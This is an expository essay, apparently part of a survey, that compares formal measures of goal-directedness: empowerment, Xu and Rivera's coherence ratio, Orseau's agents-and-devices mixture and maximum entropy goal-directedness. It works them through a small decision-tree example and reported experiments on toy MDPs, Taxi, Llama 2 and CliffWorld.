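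Nine of the tree's 18 deterministic policies begin by going right, with three ending at each of B, C and D. Ending at each of these states is optimal for 25% of rewards, so going right is optimal for 75%. No complete deterministic policy in the tree is optimal for more than 25%, because the system has to press one of the buttons, which rules out the other two end states.

Adding exits makes the move suit more rewards and each complete policy fewer:

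| Exits at the junction | Going right: optimal | Going right: within 0.1 | "Right, then B": optimal | "Right, then B": within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 25% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 97% | 10% | 20% |
| 99 | 99% | almost 100% | 1% | 11% |

In the last row, the best end state is nearly always worth close to 1, so B is near-optimal roughly when it is worth more than 0.9. Almost all of the 11% therefore comes from the margin.

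Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. A system that goes right and presses each button a third of the time earns the average reward of B, C and D. This comes within 0.1 of the best end state for only about 7% of rewards, compared with 35% for always going to B. Random choice avoids the worst outcomes but almost always wastes some presses on worse buttons.

The first move affects the average return less than the choice of button that follows. A system that can choose freely according to its reward gets 0.80 on average. If we force it to go right first and then let it choose, it gets 0.75. If we force it to go to B, it gets 0.50. Requiring every system to go right therefore lowers the average return by 0.05, and requiring them all to choose the same button lowers it by another 0.25.

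A simulation outside the tree also suggests that different goals usually require different complete policies. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each goal was to reach one particular outcome, and each task lasted one step, so an action was a whole policy. In about two-thirds of the situations, every goal had a different best action. In the rest, at least two goals shared one. Broader goals such as "B or C" would presumably overlap more often.

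### The hoarder

A man saves half his salary for 40 years, never spends any of it and dies with two million euros in the bank. For the first ten years, his saving is a sensible start towards many goals, such as buying a boat or paying for his daughter's education. But if he wanted a boat, he would have to buy one eventually.

We can represent the hoarder in the tree by adding a fourth button at the junction, marked "wait", which leaves the system there until the run ends. The junction carries no reward, so his policy of "right, then wait" always earns nothing. It is within 0.1 of optimal only if A, B, C and D are all worth 0.1 or less, which happens for one reward function in 10,000. Only the first move of his policy, "right", is near-optimal for many reward functions.

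The whole policy does make sense for someone who likes having money. If we give the junction its own random reward, it becomes a fifth end state, and "right, then wait" is optimal for 20% of rewards, which is no more than for going to B.

Hoarding can look right at every step and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose the money grows by 5% a year and the man multiplies the value of spending by 0.97 for each year he has to wait. Waiting another year raises the value of his eventual purchase by almost 2%, since 1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02. If he will live forever, he can improve any plan to spend in a particular year by waiting one more, so there is no best plan. If he follows this reasoning every year, he never gets anything for his money.

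### The collector

A collector of old coins tries to get as many as she can. Her friends don't know whether she values every coin equally, cares less about each new one, or wants a bigger collection than her brother's. The same policy, from start to finish, is near-optimal for all three goals, because having more coins helps with each of them and none requires her to give any up.

Suppose the end states contain 1 coin at A, 2 at B, 5 at C and 3 at D. "Right, then C" is optimal for every reward that increases with the number of coins. The 25% limit still holds when rewards of every kind are counted, since only one draw in 24 ranks the four end states by their number of coins. The collector's policy suits all of her possible goals because they all rank the end states this way.

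These goals can still differ in substance. Suppose the collector can choose between 100 coins for certain and a coin toss for 300 or nothing. If every coin matters equally to her, she should take the toss, which gives 150 on average. If the value of her collection is the square root of its size, she should take the 100 coins, which are worth 10 to her, while the toss is worth about 8.7 on average. Her goal is therefore ambiguous in the sense of the previous section, even to someone who has watched her whole career, but the friends can be fairly sure that it involves coins.

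Gathering resources can be a whole policy or only the first part of one, and which it is can depend on who spends the resources. A fund manager may work her whole career growing other people's money. Her clients want houses, hospitals and racehorses, and the same investments suit nearly all of them. Her policy can be complete without any spending because her clients do that later. The combined policy of the manager and one client includes buying something specific, such as a hospital or a racehorse, so it no longer suits the other goals.

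### An agent that only wants options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a measure of how good a situation is that would work for any organism without a task-specific goal. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a person's bank account all provide options. Their measure, empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later observations:

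empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, S is what it observes at the end, and I is the information in bits that S gives about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end results the agent can tell apart. At the original junction, empowerment for one step is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. At state A, it is log₂ 1 = 0, because the three idle buttons all have the same result.

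*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* summarises the idea of empowerment as keeping one's options open when everything else is equal. The paper computes empowerment on a large grid where an agent can stand still or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Over five steps, an agent on an empty grid has 5.93 bits of empowerment. If it can see and push a box, it has up to 7.79 bits near the box, whether or not it has any use for the box, because it can bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's.

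This is useful for someone who doesn't yet know what they'll need. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. An agent that maximises empowerment keeps its options open without even a future use in mind. In the tree with the "wait" button, it goes right and then waits at the junction. It has 2 bits of empowerment there, because it can reach B, C or D or stay where it is, and it would have none in any of the end states.

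An agent that maximises empowerment acts as the hoarder does, so the same numbers apply. Its first move is optimal for 75% of rewards on the four end states, but its whole policy is near-optimal for only one in 10,000. Salge and colleagues point out the practical problem that such an agent won't seek out a goal state unless that state happens to be highly empowered. Sometimes the goal state is highly empowered, and they list balancing a pole on a moving cart among the tasks that empowerment handles well. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) studied this task in *Keep Your Options Open* without giving the system the goal of keeping the pole upright.

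Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency, argues that once an agent chooses its actions to serve an objective, it has fewer actions available and less empowerment. For example, a system that is certain to press button 2 has only one possible future at the junction, however many buttons there are.

The available options may not be useful for any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that controls what a person can do over three steps. In one mode, the person can flip any of seven switches but can't achieve any of four possible goals. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can achieve any of the goals. The person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first mode and 3.7 in the second, so a robot that tried to maximise empowerment would choose the first. If POWER is averaged over only those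 four goals, it is higher in the second mode.

An observer can describe the empowerment-maximiser's whole policy with a reward function that gives each state a reward equal to its empowerment. In the tree, the junction gets 2 and every end state gets 0, which makes "right, then wait" optimal. So the agent has a goal in the formal sense, which is to stay where it has options, and taking one of them would reduce its reward.

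## Scores that add up over many rewards

Going right and pressing button 1 is the best plan for a quarter of the tree's rewards, and Xu and Rivera build a goal-directedness score from shares like this one. Suppose one person picks a goal at random and pursues it well, while another picks actions at random. A policy counts as goal-directed if the first person is more likely than the second to end up with it. Xu first published the score online, under the name "coherence", in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* with Richard Ngo and Martín Soto.

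### Two ways to draw a policy

*Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks a random action in every state, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely. *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) draws a random reward function and then picks at random one of the policies that are optimal for it. The score of a policy π is the ratio of its chances under the two procedures:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

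A policy with a score of 1 is equally likely to come from either procedure. A higher score is evidence that the policy came from URS, and a lower one that it came from UPS.

In the tree, UPS gives each of the 18 deterministic policies a chance of 1/18. Under URS, B is the best end state in a quarter of draws. Three policies are then optimal, one for each idle button at A, so each has a chance of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 and a score of 18/12 = 1.5. Policies that end at C or D also score 1.5. When A is the best end state, nine policies are optimal, because the system can have any plan for the idle buttons and for the junction it never visits. Each of these has a chance of 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36 and a score of 0.5.

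We can get the same numbers by looking only at where the system ends up. A random policy goes left half the time, and left is best for a quarter of rewards, so the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A random policy reaches B one time in six, and B is also best for a quarter of rewards, so the ratio is 0.25/(1/6) = 1.5.

If every reward function has exactly one optimal policy, a policy's chance under URS is just the share of rewards for which it is optimal. Its chance under UPS is 1 divided by the number of policies. The score is then

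G(π) = number of policies × share of rewards for which π is optimal

So, except for ties, a higher score means that a policy is compatible with a larger set of rewards. Xu and Rivera intend this, and write that policies that are optimal or almost optimal for a broader class of rewards will score higher. But this is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a system's goal from a high score, since the top-scoring policies in an environment are the ones that fit the most goals.

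Ties affect the scores in the tree. "Right, then B" and going left are each optimal for 25% of rewards, but "right, then B" scores 1.5 and going left scores 0.5, because the quarter for going left is split among nine policies instead of three. The formula works better with the strict definition of optimality, under which a policy must also take the best action in states it never reaches. Every reward then has three optimal policies. A policy that goes left must also include the best button at the junction, so it is optimal for only a twelfth of rewards, a third as many as "right, then B".

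If we draw only rewards that increase with the number of coins, the coin collector's policy, "right, then C", is always optimal and scores 18 × 1/3 = 6, the highest score any policy can get in this tree. But her friends still don't know which of her possible goals she has.

### What moves the score

The link between a high score and a large compatible set holds only within one environment. Changing the number of exits at the junction breaks it:

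| Exits at the junction | "Right, then B" is optimal for | G of "right, then B" | G of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of rewards | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With more exits, B is the best end state for fewer rewards, but a random policy's chance of reaching B falls even faster, so the score rises. A system whose goal is A and that always goes left to reach it scores 0.02 in the last row, far below a random policy.

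Xu and Rivera would welcome low scores for some systems of this kind. They argue loosely that short-sighted policies will score badly, because once a system has taken one large immediate reward, many policies are about equally good and each gets only a small share of the credit. But a system whose goal is A scores badly because that goal is easy to reach by accident. The system isn't short-sighted, since both routes in the tree take two moves.

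They also allow for imperfect agents by drawing a margin first and then a policy whose return is within that margin of the best. With a fixed margin of 0.1, the score of "right, then B" falls from 1.5 to 1.41, and the score of a policy that goes left rises from 0.5 to 0.59. "Right, then B" is compatible with more rewards than before, but its score still falls because each reward also has more near-optimal policies. With a margin of 1, every policy is near-optimal for every reward, so all the scores are 1.

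### From a ratio to a classifier

We can work out the scores by hand for 18 policies, but an environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, over a million, and a random reward will hardly ever make a particular one optimal. Xu and Rivera therefore estimate the score indirectly.

Suppose someone flips a coin, draws a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and shows us only the policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability p that the coin landed heads is

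p = ½ P(π | URS) / (½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS))

The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π | UPS) gives p = G/(G + 1), and rearranging this gives

G = p / (1 − p)

So a program that can estimate p can also estimate G. The researchers can produce as many labelled examples as they like by drawing policies in both ways, then train a classifier, a program that learns from these examples to guess which procedure a policy came from. In the tree, a perfect classifier would give p = 0.6 for any policy that goes right and p = 1/3 for any that goes left.

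### Agents and devices

An older method leads to almost the same formula. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from Dennett's idea that we can describe any system in more than one way. They call a system an *agent* when we describe it by the goal it pursues, and a *device* when we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A thermostat's rule ("if it's too cold, start heating") is about as simple as its goal ("keep the room near 20 degrees"). For a neural network that plays Go, the goal is much simpler than the rule, because the goal is to win at Go and the rule is an enormous list of numbers.

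To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues build a mixture of agents. Each goal u on a list gets a weight, w(u), and the probability of some behaviour y is the weighted average of its probabilities under the different goals:

M_agent(y) = Σ w(u) × P(y | an agent with goal u)

They build M_device(y) in the same way from a list of devices. If an observer thinks at the start that agents and devices are equally likely, then after seeing y she should believe that the system is an agent with probability

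P(agent | y) = M_agent(y) / (M_agent(y) + M_device(y))

This is the classifier's formula with agents in place of URS and devices in place of UPS. Xu and Rivera point out the similarity and describe UPS as a rough approximation to the mixture of devices, which they find more elegant.

For the tree, the list has four equally likely goals, which are to reach A, B, C or D. Agents always act optimally, and the only device on the list moves at random.

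| Observed so far | Chance if an agent | Chance if a device | P(agent) | Goals still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.60 | B, C, D |
| right, then B | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.60 | B |
| left | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.33 | A |

After "right", the observer leans towards "agent", but three goals are still tied. When the system then presses button 1, she learns which goal an agent would have, but the probability that it is an agent stays at 0.60 because she expected each button with probability 1/3 on either hypothesis. A device would press a button at random, while an agent would press the button for its goal, and the three goals are equally likely. After "left", she knows immediately which goal an agent would have, but she thinks the system is twice as likely to be a device as an agent.

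The strength of the evidence that an agent has a goal can therefore change without any change in how clearly its behaviour shows which goal it has, and vice versa. An observer can even be most certain which goal it would be when she has the least evidence that there is one.

Occasional mistakes don't change this much. If agents choose a wrong action one time in ten, the probability of "agent" is 0.58 after "right" and still 0.58 after "right, then B". The observer is then 87% sure that an agent with this behaviour wants B. Orseau and colleagues treat the error rate as unknown, and their basic version averages over all rates from 0 to 1. One move in the tree then provides no evidence, because averaged over all those rates, an agent's first move is as likely to be wrong as right.

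Repetition can matter more, depending on what the observer means by a random device. If the device makes fresh random choices on every run, seeing "right, then B" a second time raises the probability of "agent" from 0.60 to 0.90. But UPS draws one random policy and keeps it. A system with a fixed policy repeats "right, then B" on every run whether or not it has a goal, so the probability stays at 0.60 however long she watches.

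### Four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four balloons are the listed goals. Each listed device responds only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices.

The results mostly match what a person would say. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. When it ran in circles for 25 steps or followed the walls, that probability was close to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach. After 100 random moves, the probability of "device" was 92%, though neither description predicted the moves well.

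In one run, the triangle switched goals partway and went to the green balloon. Orseau and colleagues handled such cases by adding agents that occasionally switch goals. Without them, the run would have looked like the work of a device, but including them made the run as a whole overwhelmingly more probable for an agent. Even so, between steps 3 and 19 the method could rule out only the magenta balloon as the triangle's target, leaving three possibilities.

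The verdict therefore depends on what is in the lists. If we replace the random device in the tree example with one that goes right nine times in ten, like a ball on a sloping floor, the probability of "agent" after "right" drops from 0.60 to 0.45, even though the system's behavior is the same.

Putting every possible device on the list doesn't help either. Orseau and colleagues consider a list that contains every computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of these programs work out the best plan for a goal and carry it out, so a device can copy any agent by including a planner. The planner adds only a fixed length to the program, which limits how far evidence can ever favour the agent explanation over the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, but this may lead to the opposite problem, where everything looks like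 an agent because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning.

Simon McGregor, listed on the 2018 paper as Simon McGregor McGill, has since come to doubt the whole approach. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents this way, even in principle. They argue that for any deterministic policy, one can invent a world where the system has a three in four chance of success at every step as long as it does exactly what the policy prescribes, and no chance after any deviation. The policy is then the only optimal one in that world, so an observer can always describe a deterministic system as an ideal agent that believes it lives there.

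*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), by the same team, concludes that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, though possibly only in a trivial way, and that there are usually many such interpretations. The team regards this as a strength because it fits Dennett's view that the intentional stance is a choice.

The invented world resembles the reward function that rewards an agent for whatever it does. That reward was easy to exclude from the tree, but the invented world is harder to exclude because McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose what the agent believes about its surroundings as well as what it wants. Orseau's triangle, by contrast, had to be heading for one of four balloons on a map that the observer also knew. Those restrictions give the question "agent or device?" a definite answer, but only relative to them, as the subtitle of the 2018 paper,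 *A Relative Definition of Agency*, indicates.

### Ten thousand small environments

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tested their classifier on 10,000 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states, four actions and a discount rate of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the system in the same state. They solved half of the MDPs for random rewards and gave the other half random policies. Then they trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), to tell the solved half from the random half without access to the rewards.

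Self-loops were the best clue. The next best was the number of states reachable in one step from the states the system visited, followed by the number of steps before it entered a loop. Policies with fewer self-loops and more reachable states looked more like products of URS. Combining several clues improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and the neural network did no better than the regression.

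The tree suggests why self-loops are such a good clue. A random policy gets stuck at A half the time, though staying there is optimal for only a quarter of rewards. In the larger environments, a random policy picks a self-loop in at least a quarter of states on average, regardless of the state's reward, while an optimal policy has reason to stay only where the reward is good. Xu and Rivera connect these clues with power-seeking, though they chose some of them because Turner and colleagues' work had suggested that connection.

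The pattern depended on how the researchers built the environments. They also tried MDPs in which each action led to random states with random probabilities, without guaranteed self-loops. When they drew 10,000 rewards for such an MDP and found an optimal policy for each, almost every policy was different. The most common one appeared between one and three times. The optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all policies, so a classifier had little to learn from. Results were similar, but slightly weaker, when each action always led to a single randomly chosen state.

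If we remove the junction from the tree and put four buttons at the start, leading directly to A, B, C and D, there are now four policies, each optimal for a quarter of rewards, and they all score 1. A system that always goes to B because it wants B scores the same as one that chose its policy by flipping coins. The scores of all policies in an environment always average 1, because their chances under URS add up to 1, so one policy can score high only if others score low. When the environment favours no policy over any other, G can't detect goal-directedness.

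If those unstructured MDPs also had ten states and four actions, however, 10,000 draws were too few to show that the spread was even. With a million equally likely policies, the most common one would typically come up twice. If the optimal policies all came from one tenth of the million, policies in that tenth would have an average score of 10, but the most common one would typically come up only three times, which is still within the reported range.

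### Sparse rewards

People usually want a few things and are indifferent to most others, so a reward function that assigns an unrelated number to every state is an odd goal. Xu and Rivera therefore introduce *uniform sparsity sampling* (USS), which gives random rewards to a random selection of states or transitions and zero, or nearly zero, to the rest, then draws an optimal policy as before. They expect these policies to be more far-sighted, since the system may have to travel a long way to find any reward.

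They can compare USS with UPS, or with URS. In the second case the score shows whether a policy suits simple goals in particular, given that it already suits some goals. The three ratios fit together:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = P(π | USS) / P(π | URS) × P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

USS is an attempt to favour goals that someone could state in a sentence, but it still adds up over all of them. In the tree, suppose USS gives rewards between 0 and 1 to a random selection of end states and 0 to the others. The best end state is always one of those selected, and each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Each of the 18 policies therefore has the same probability as under URS, so the ratio of USS to URS is 1 for every policy. An observer who sees "Right, then B" can't tell from this ratio whether the system's goal rewards only B or gives rewards to all four end states.

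Similarly, in the small MDPs, the classifiers could distinguish URS from UPS and USS from UPS, but not USS from URS. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* notes that the URS-versus-UPS and USS-versus-UPS scores were approximately equal there, which leaves little difference for a USS-versus-URS classifier to detect. It suggests that a more complicated environment or a better classifier might help. More extreme sparsity creates a different problem, because when only one transition carries a reward and the system can get from any state to any other, most policies aren't optimal for any such reward and score zero.

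### The taxi

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a larger environment with 500 states and six actions. It is a standard reinforcement learning task in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop her off at the right place. They trained 50 policies by trial and error on sparse rewards, covering about 1% of states, and another 50 on rewards for every state. This time their classifiers, neural networks designed for graphs, did learn to separate USS from URS.

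It was less clear what the classifiers had learned. As expected, they rated policies trained on the taxi's normal task as products of URS rather than UPS. The researchers then altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half of the states where it had stayed put. This should have disrupted a good plan, but the classifiers rated the altered policies even more strongly as products of URS.

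Another test used a criterion from the researcher John Wentworth. Suppose a policy moves from X to Y and then back to X, when it could have stayed at either. If it gets no reward along the way, it can't be heading for any later goal, because it would have to prefer each place to the other. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in their taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops like this, but the ratings stayed about the same. The ratings also didn't change when they swapped south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off throughout the policies.

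Swapping actions in this way doesn't change how often the taxi stays where it is. Xu and Rivera conclude that their classifiers were probably measuring something like that instead of coherence in Wentworth's sense. They also question the criterion, since an ordinary taxi policy departed further from it as training went on, and they call the taxi tests inconclusive. Calling them inconclusive seems generous to the classifiers. A taxi that drives north whenever it should drive south is a very clear case of a spoiled plan, and the scores missed it. In principle, G depends on how likely a policy is under each of two procedures, but a classifier can do well on its training examples by learning any side effect of those procedures.

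### Training signals and given goals

The last of the 2024 experiments replaced rewards with training signals. Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, and others from a single random token. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the models' internal activity. It also correctly ordered copies trained on a second set of problems, placing those that had learned from ten tokens between those that had learned from one and those that had learned from all. Xu and Rivera report accuracy above 70% and describe the results as preliminary.

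Both groups of copies were learning the same task, predicting the text of mathematics problems and their solutions, so the classifier can't have separated them by their goals. At best it detected how sparse the training signal had been. It is a further assumption that a sparse signal makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera also acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up on quirks of the training process, and they tried only one kind of model.

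Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal leaves a recognisable trace inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because very different weights can perform the same task, but they allow that the classifier's limitations may be to blame. Their result counts against using this method to identify *which* goal a network has. It is weaker evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used a model's activity instead of its weights and were looking only for a difference of degree.

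An observer can avoid having to infer a system's goal by assigning one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with tasks such as building a tower of blocks. An agent scores 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than choosing at random. An agent that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if it does as well as that limitation allows.

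Suppose we tell the system in the tree to maximize the sample reward. Random choices earn 0.57 on average and the best plan earns 0.8, so going to C scores 1, going left to A scores 0.14, and going to D scores less than zero. If button 2 is too stiff to press, going left becomes the system's best option and scores 1. A system that wants A also scores 1 if its task is to reach A, instead of the 0.5 it gets from G. But if the observer names the sample reward when the system wants A, the same trip scores 0.14, and she may conclude that the system is hardly trying even though it is fully committed to reaching A.

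## Scores that look for the best-fitting reward

Xu and Rivera's ratio and Orseau's mixture of agents both average over many goals, but MacDermott and colleagues' score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), depends only on the goal that best predicts the behaviour. This is closer to how people usually judge each other. If a neighbour drives to her allotment every evening, we explain it by her love of gardening, and the fact that a love of sailing would have predicted something else doesn't weaken that explanation.

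### From a utility to a prediction

MacDermott and colleagues use utility functions, which in the tree give a number to each end state, as the sample reward does. Suppose the observer wants to know how well a utility function U predicts what the system does. She first has to decide how a system with this goal would behave. Expecting it to act optimally would be too strict, because a mouse can want cheese and still be clumsy at getting it. So for every average utility that some policy could earn, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that earns exactly that much. Its choices have no pattern beyond what is needed to earn that amount.

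They prove that in an MDP all of these policies have the form

m(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in state s. This is the entropy-regularised agent again, with β = 1/λ. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, allowing for the agent's own randomness later on. With β = 0 the policy is completely random. As β grows, it makes fewer mistakes, and with a negative β it prefers the worse actions.

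The score of a policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( ln m(aₜ|sₜ) − ln(1/kₜ) ) ]

The maximum is over β, the sum runs over the system's moves, and kₜ is the number of actions available at move t. The first term is larger when the model gives a high probability to the system's actions. The second is the same quantity for random guessing, so the difference is the model's improvement over guessing.

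The mouse with cheese on its left or right makes one move with two options, so a guesser's average log probability is ln(1/2) = −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese four times in five, the best model also predicts "towards" with probability 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. The score is the difference between the two, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, a model with a very large β predicts every move with near certainty, and the score approaches its limit of 0.69.

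Because β is chosen separately for each utility, the scale of the utility doesn't affect the score. If U doubles, β halves and the model stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if β were fixed at 1, the same mouse would look more goal-directed towards 2U than towards U, since the log probability for a mouse that always finds the cheese would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the score either, so potential shaping makes no difference in the tree. A constant utility always scores zero, because it predicts random behaviour for every value of β.

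### Many utilities with the same score

In the tree, a random policy goes right and presses button 1 with probability 1/6. A utility that makes B strictly the best end state predicts "right, then B" with certainty when β is very large. The score is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, the highest any policy can get in this tree. The exponential of the score is 6, because the best model makes the behaviour six times as probable as random choice does.

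Often the observer doesn't have a particular utility in mind. She may suspect that a video site is trying to change its users' tastes without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues then take the maximum over a whole class of utilities:

MEG_class(π) = max MEG_U(π), over all U in the class

The class can contain every utility that depends on some chosen *target variables*. In the tree, the natural target is the end state.

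Many utilities can share this maximum. "Right, then B" scores 1.79 for every utility that ranks B strictly first or strictly last, and each group makes up a quarter of random draws. Utilities that rank B last are included because a very negative β predicts the worst choice as confidently as a very positive β predicts the best. In the sample reward, B is worth 0.3, less than any other end state, so a system that always goes to B gets a perfect score for that reward despite always ending in the worst state.

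MacDermott and colleagues think this is defensible, because reliably doing the worst possible thing is as hard to do by accident as reliably doing the best. A chess player who loses every game in the fewest possible moves must understand chess. For readers who dislike the result, they offer a signed variant, which multiplies the score by the sign of

E_π[U] − E_random[U]

where the second term is the average utility of a random policy. For the sample reward, "right, then B" earns 0.3 and a random policy earns 0.57, so the signed score is −1.79. Only the quarter of utilities that rank B first still give 1.79. The sign doesn't affect the maximum if the class contains −U whenever it contains U, because the observer can always switch to the reversed utility.

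When the class includes every utility over the end states, the observer can choose utilities that reproduce how often a system reaches each end state as closely as she likes. The maximum score then depends only on how unusual those frequencies would be for a random policy, not on which goal fits. "Right, then B", "right, then C" and "right, then D" all score 1.79, while always going left scores 0.69 because a random policy goes left half the time.

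### Choosing the goal afterwards

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. This is right if the observer named the goal before watching the system. But if she picked the best-fitting goal afterward, some of the fit comes from her choice, and the score overstates the evidence.

The size of the effect depends on how many goals she could have picked. The table compares the ratio for the best-fitting goal with Xu and Rivera's score from the previous section, which averages the ratio over all possible favourite end states. A has as many idle buttons as the junction has exits.

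| Exits at the junction | MEG of "right, then B" | Ratio for the best-fitting goal | Average ratio over all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.89 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 99 | 5.29 | 198 | 1.98 |

With 99 exits, the behaviour is 198 times as probable under the best-fitting goal as under random choice. But if the observer considered 100 possible favourites, all equally likely beforehand, the behaviour is only about twice as probable if the system has some goal as if it acts at random. The high score is strong evidence of a goal only if the observer already had reason to expect B.

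MEG can also give a near-optimal policy a score well below the maximum. In the earlier example, a person eats a muffin worth 0.99 to her when she could have had a cake worth 1. Let B be the muffin and C the cake, and let A and D be worth 0. "Right, then B" is then within 0.01 of optimal, but it scores only 1.06 out of a possible 1.79. A model with this utility predicts that the system will choose C at least as often as B, so it does little better than a coin toss at the junction. An observer would get a higher score by assuming that the system ranks B first, even if the system is actually nearly indifferent between B and C.

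### Easy goals

Suppose the system always goes right and then presses a button at random. This policy is optimal for the goal "anything but A", which gives 1 to B, C and D and 0 to A. The best model predicts the first move with certainty and the second no better than chance, so the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

For the goal "B alone", the same policy scores 0.08. It reaches B one time in three, twice as often as a random policy. The most random policy with the same success rate goes right 60% of the time. At the junction it presses button 1 on 56% of visits and the other two buttons on 22% each. Used as a model of the system, this policy wrongly predicts that the system will go left quite often and favour button 1, so its predictions are only slightly better than guessing.

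When the system succeeds every time, no policy can score more than 0.69 for "anything but A". The policy "right, then B" achieves this goal perfectly but scores only 0.69, because the model spreads its predictions over B, C and D. More generally, a policy reaches the upper limit when it is the only optimal one, apart from actions in states it never visits, and scores less when it is one of many.

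A system can do everything its goal requires and still score low if many policies are optimal for that goal. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, because a system can easily follow one of those policies by accident. If a woman's only ambition is to stay out of prison, a year of her life will provide little evidence of it, however much she cares. If the score didn't account for this, every policy would get the maximum score under a constant utility.

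The idle buttons at A affect these numbers. In MacDermott and colleagues' definition, each decision has the same options in every state. If A had only one button while the junction had three, the most random policy would go right three times in four, because there would be more choices left to randomise at the junction. A system with no goal would then appear to prefer keeping its options open.

### CliffWorld

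MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top-row squares between them are a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its action would. The goal square gives 10 points, a cliff square gives −10, and every other square gives −1.

In one experiment they made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four, along the top row and down the last column. For each version they computed an optimal policy and scored it in two ways. Known-utility MEG uses the reward they had optimised the policy for. For unknown-utility MEG, they used a small neural network to search for the utility over squares that best fitted the behaviour.

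| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores are much larger than in the tree because each of the agent's many moves adds to the total. Known-utility MEG roughly halves as the goal gets wider. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well on an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation.

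Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the real reward does. For every goal region wider than one square, the best-fitting utility therefore rewards fewer squares than the real reward does. MacDermott and colleagues confirmed this by plotting where the agents spent their time. The agent with four goal squares kept aiming for the same part of the region.

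This does no harm when measuring goal-directedness, and arguably gives a fairer score to an agent that pursues its goal perfectly. But someone who took the best-fitting utility to be the agent's goal would be wrong about what happens if the nearest goal squares disappear. An agent optimised again for the original reward would go to the remaining goal squares, which it would have no reason to do under the narrower utility.

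The table also shows that the search can fail. For a single goal square, it found a utility with an average score of 34.3, although the actual reward scores 37.8. Either the search missed a better utility or the network couldn't represent the actual reward closely enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm only gives a lower bound on the maximum score, since it improves the utility in small steps and may stop at a local maximum. A low score may therefore mean only that the search hasn't found the goal.

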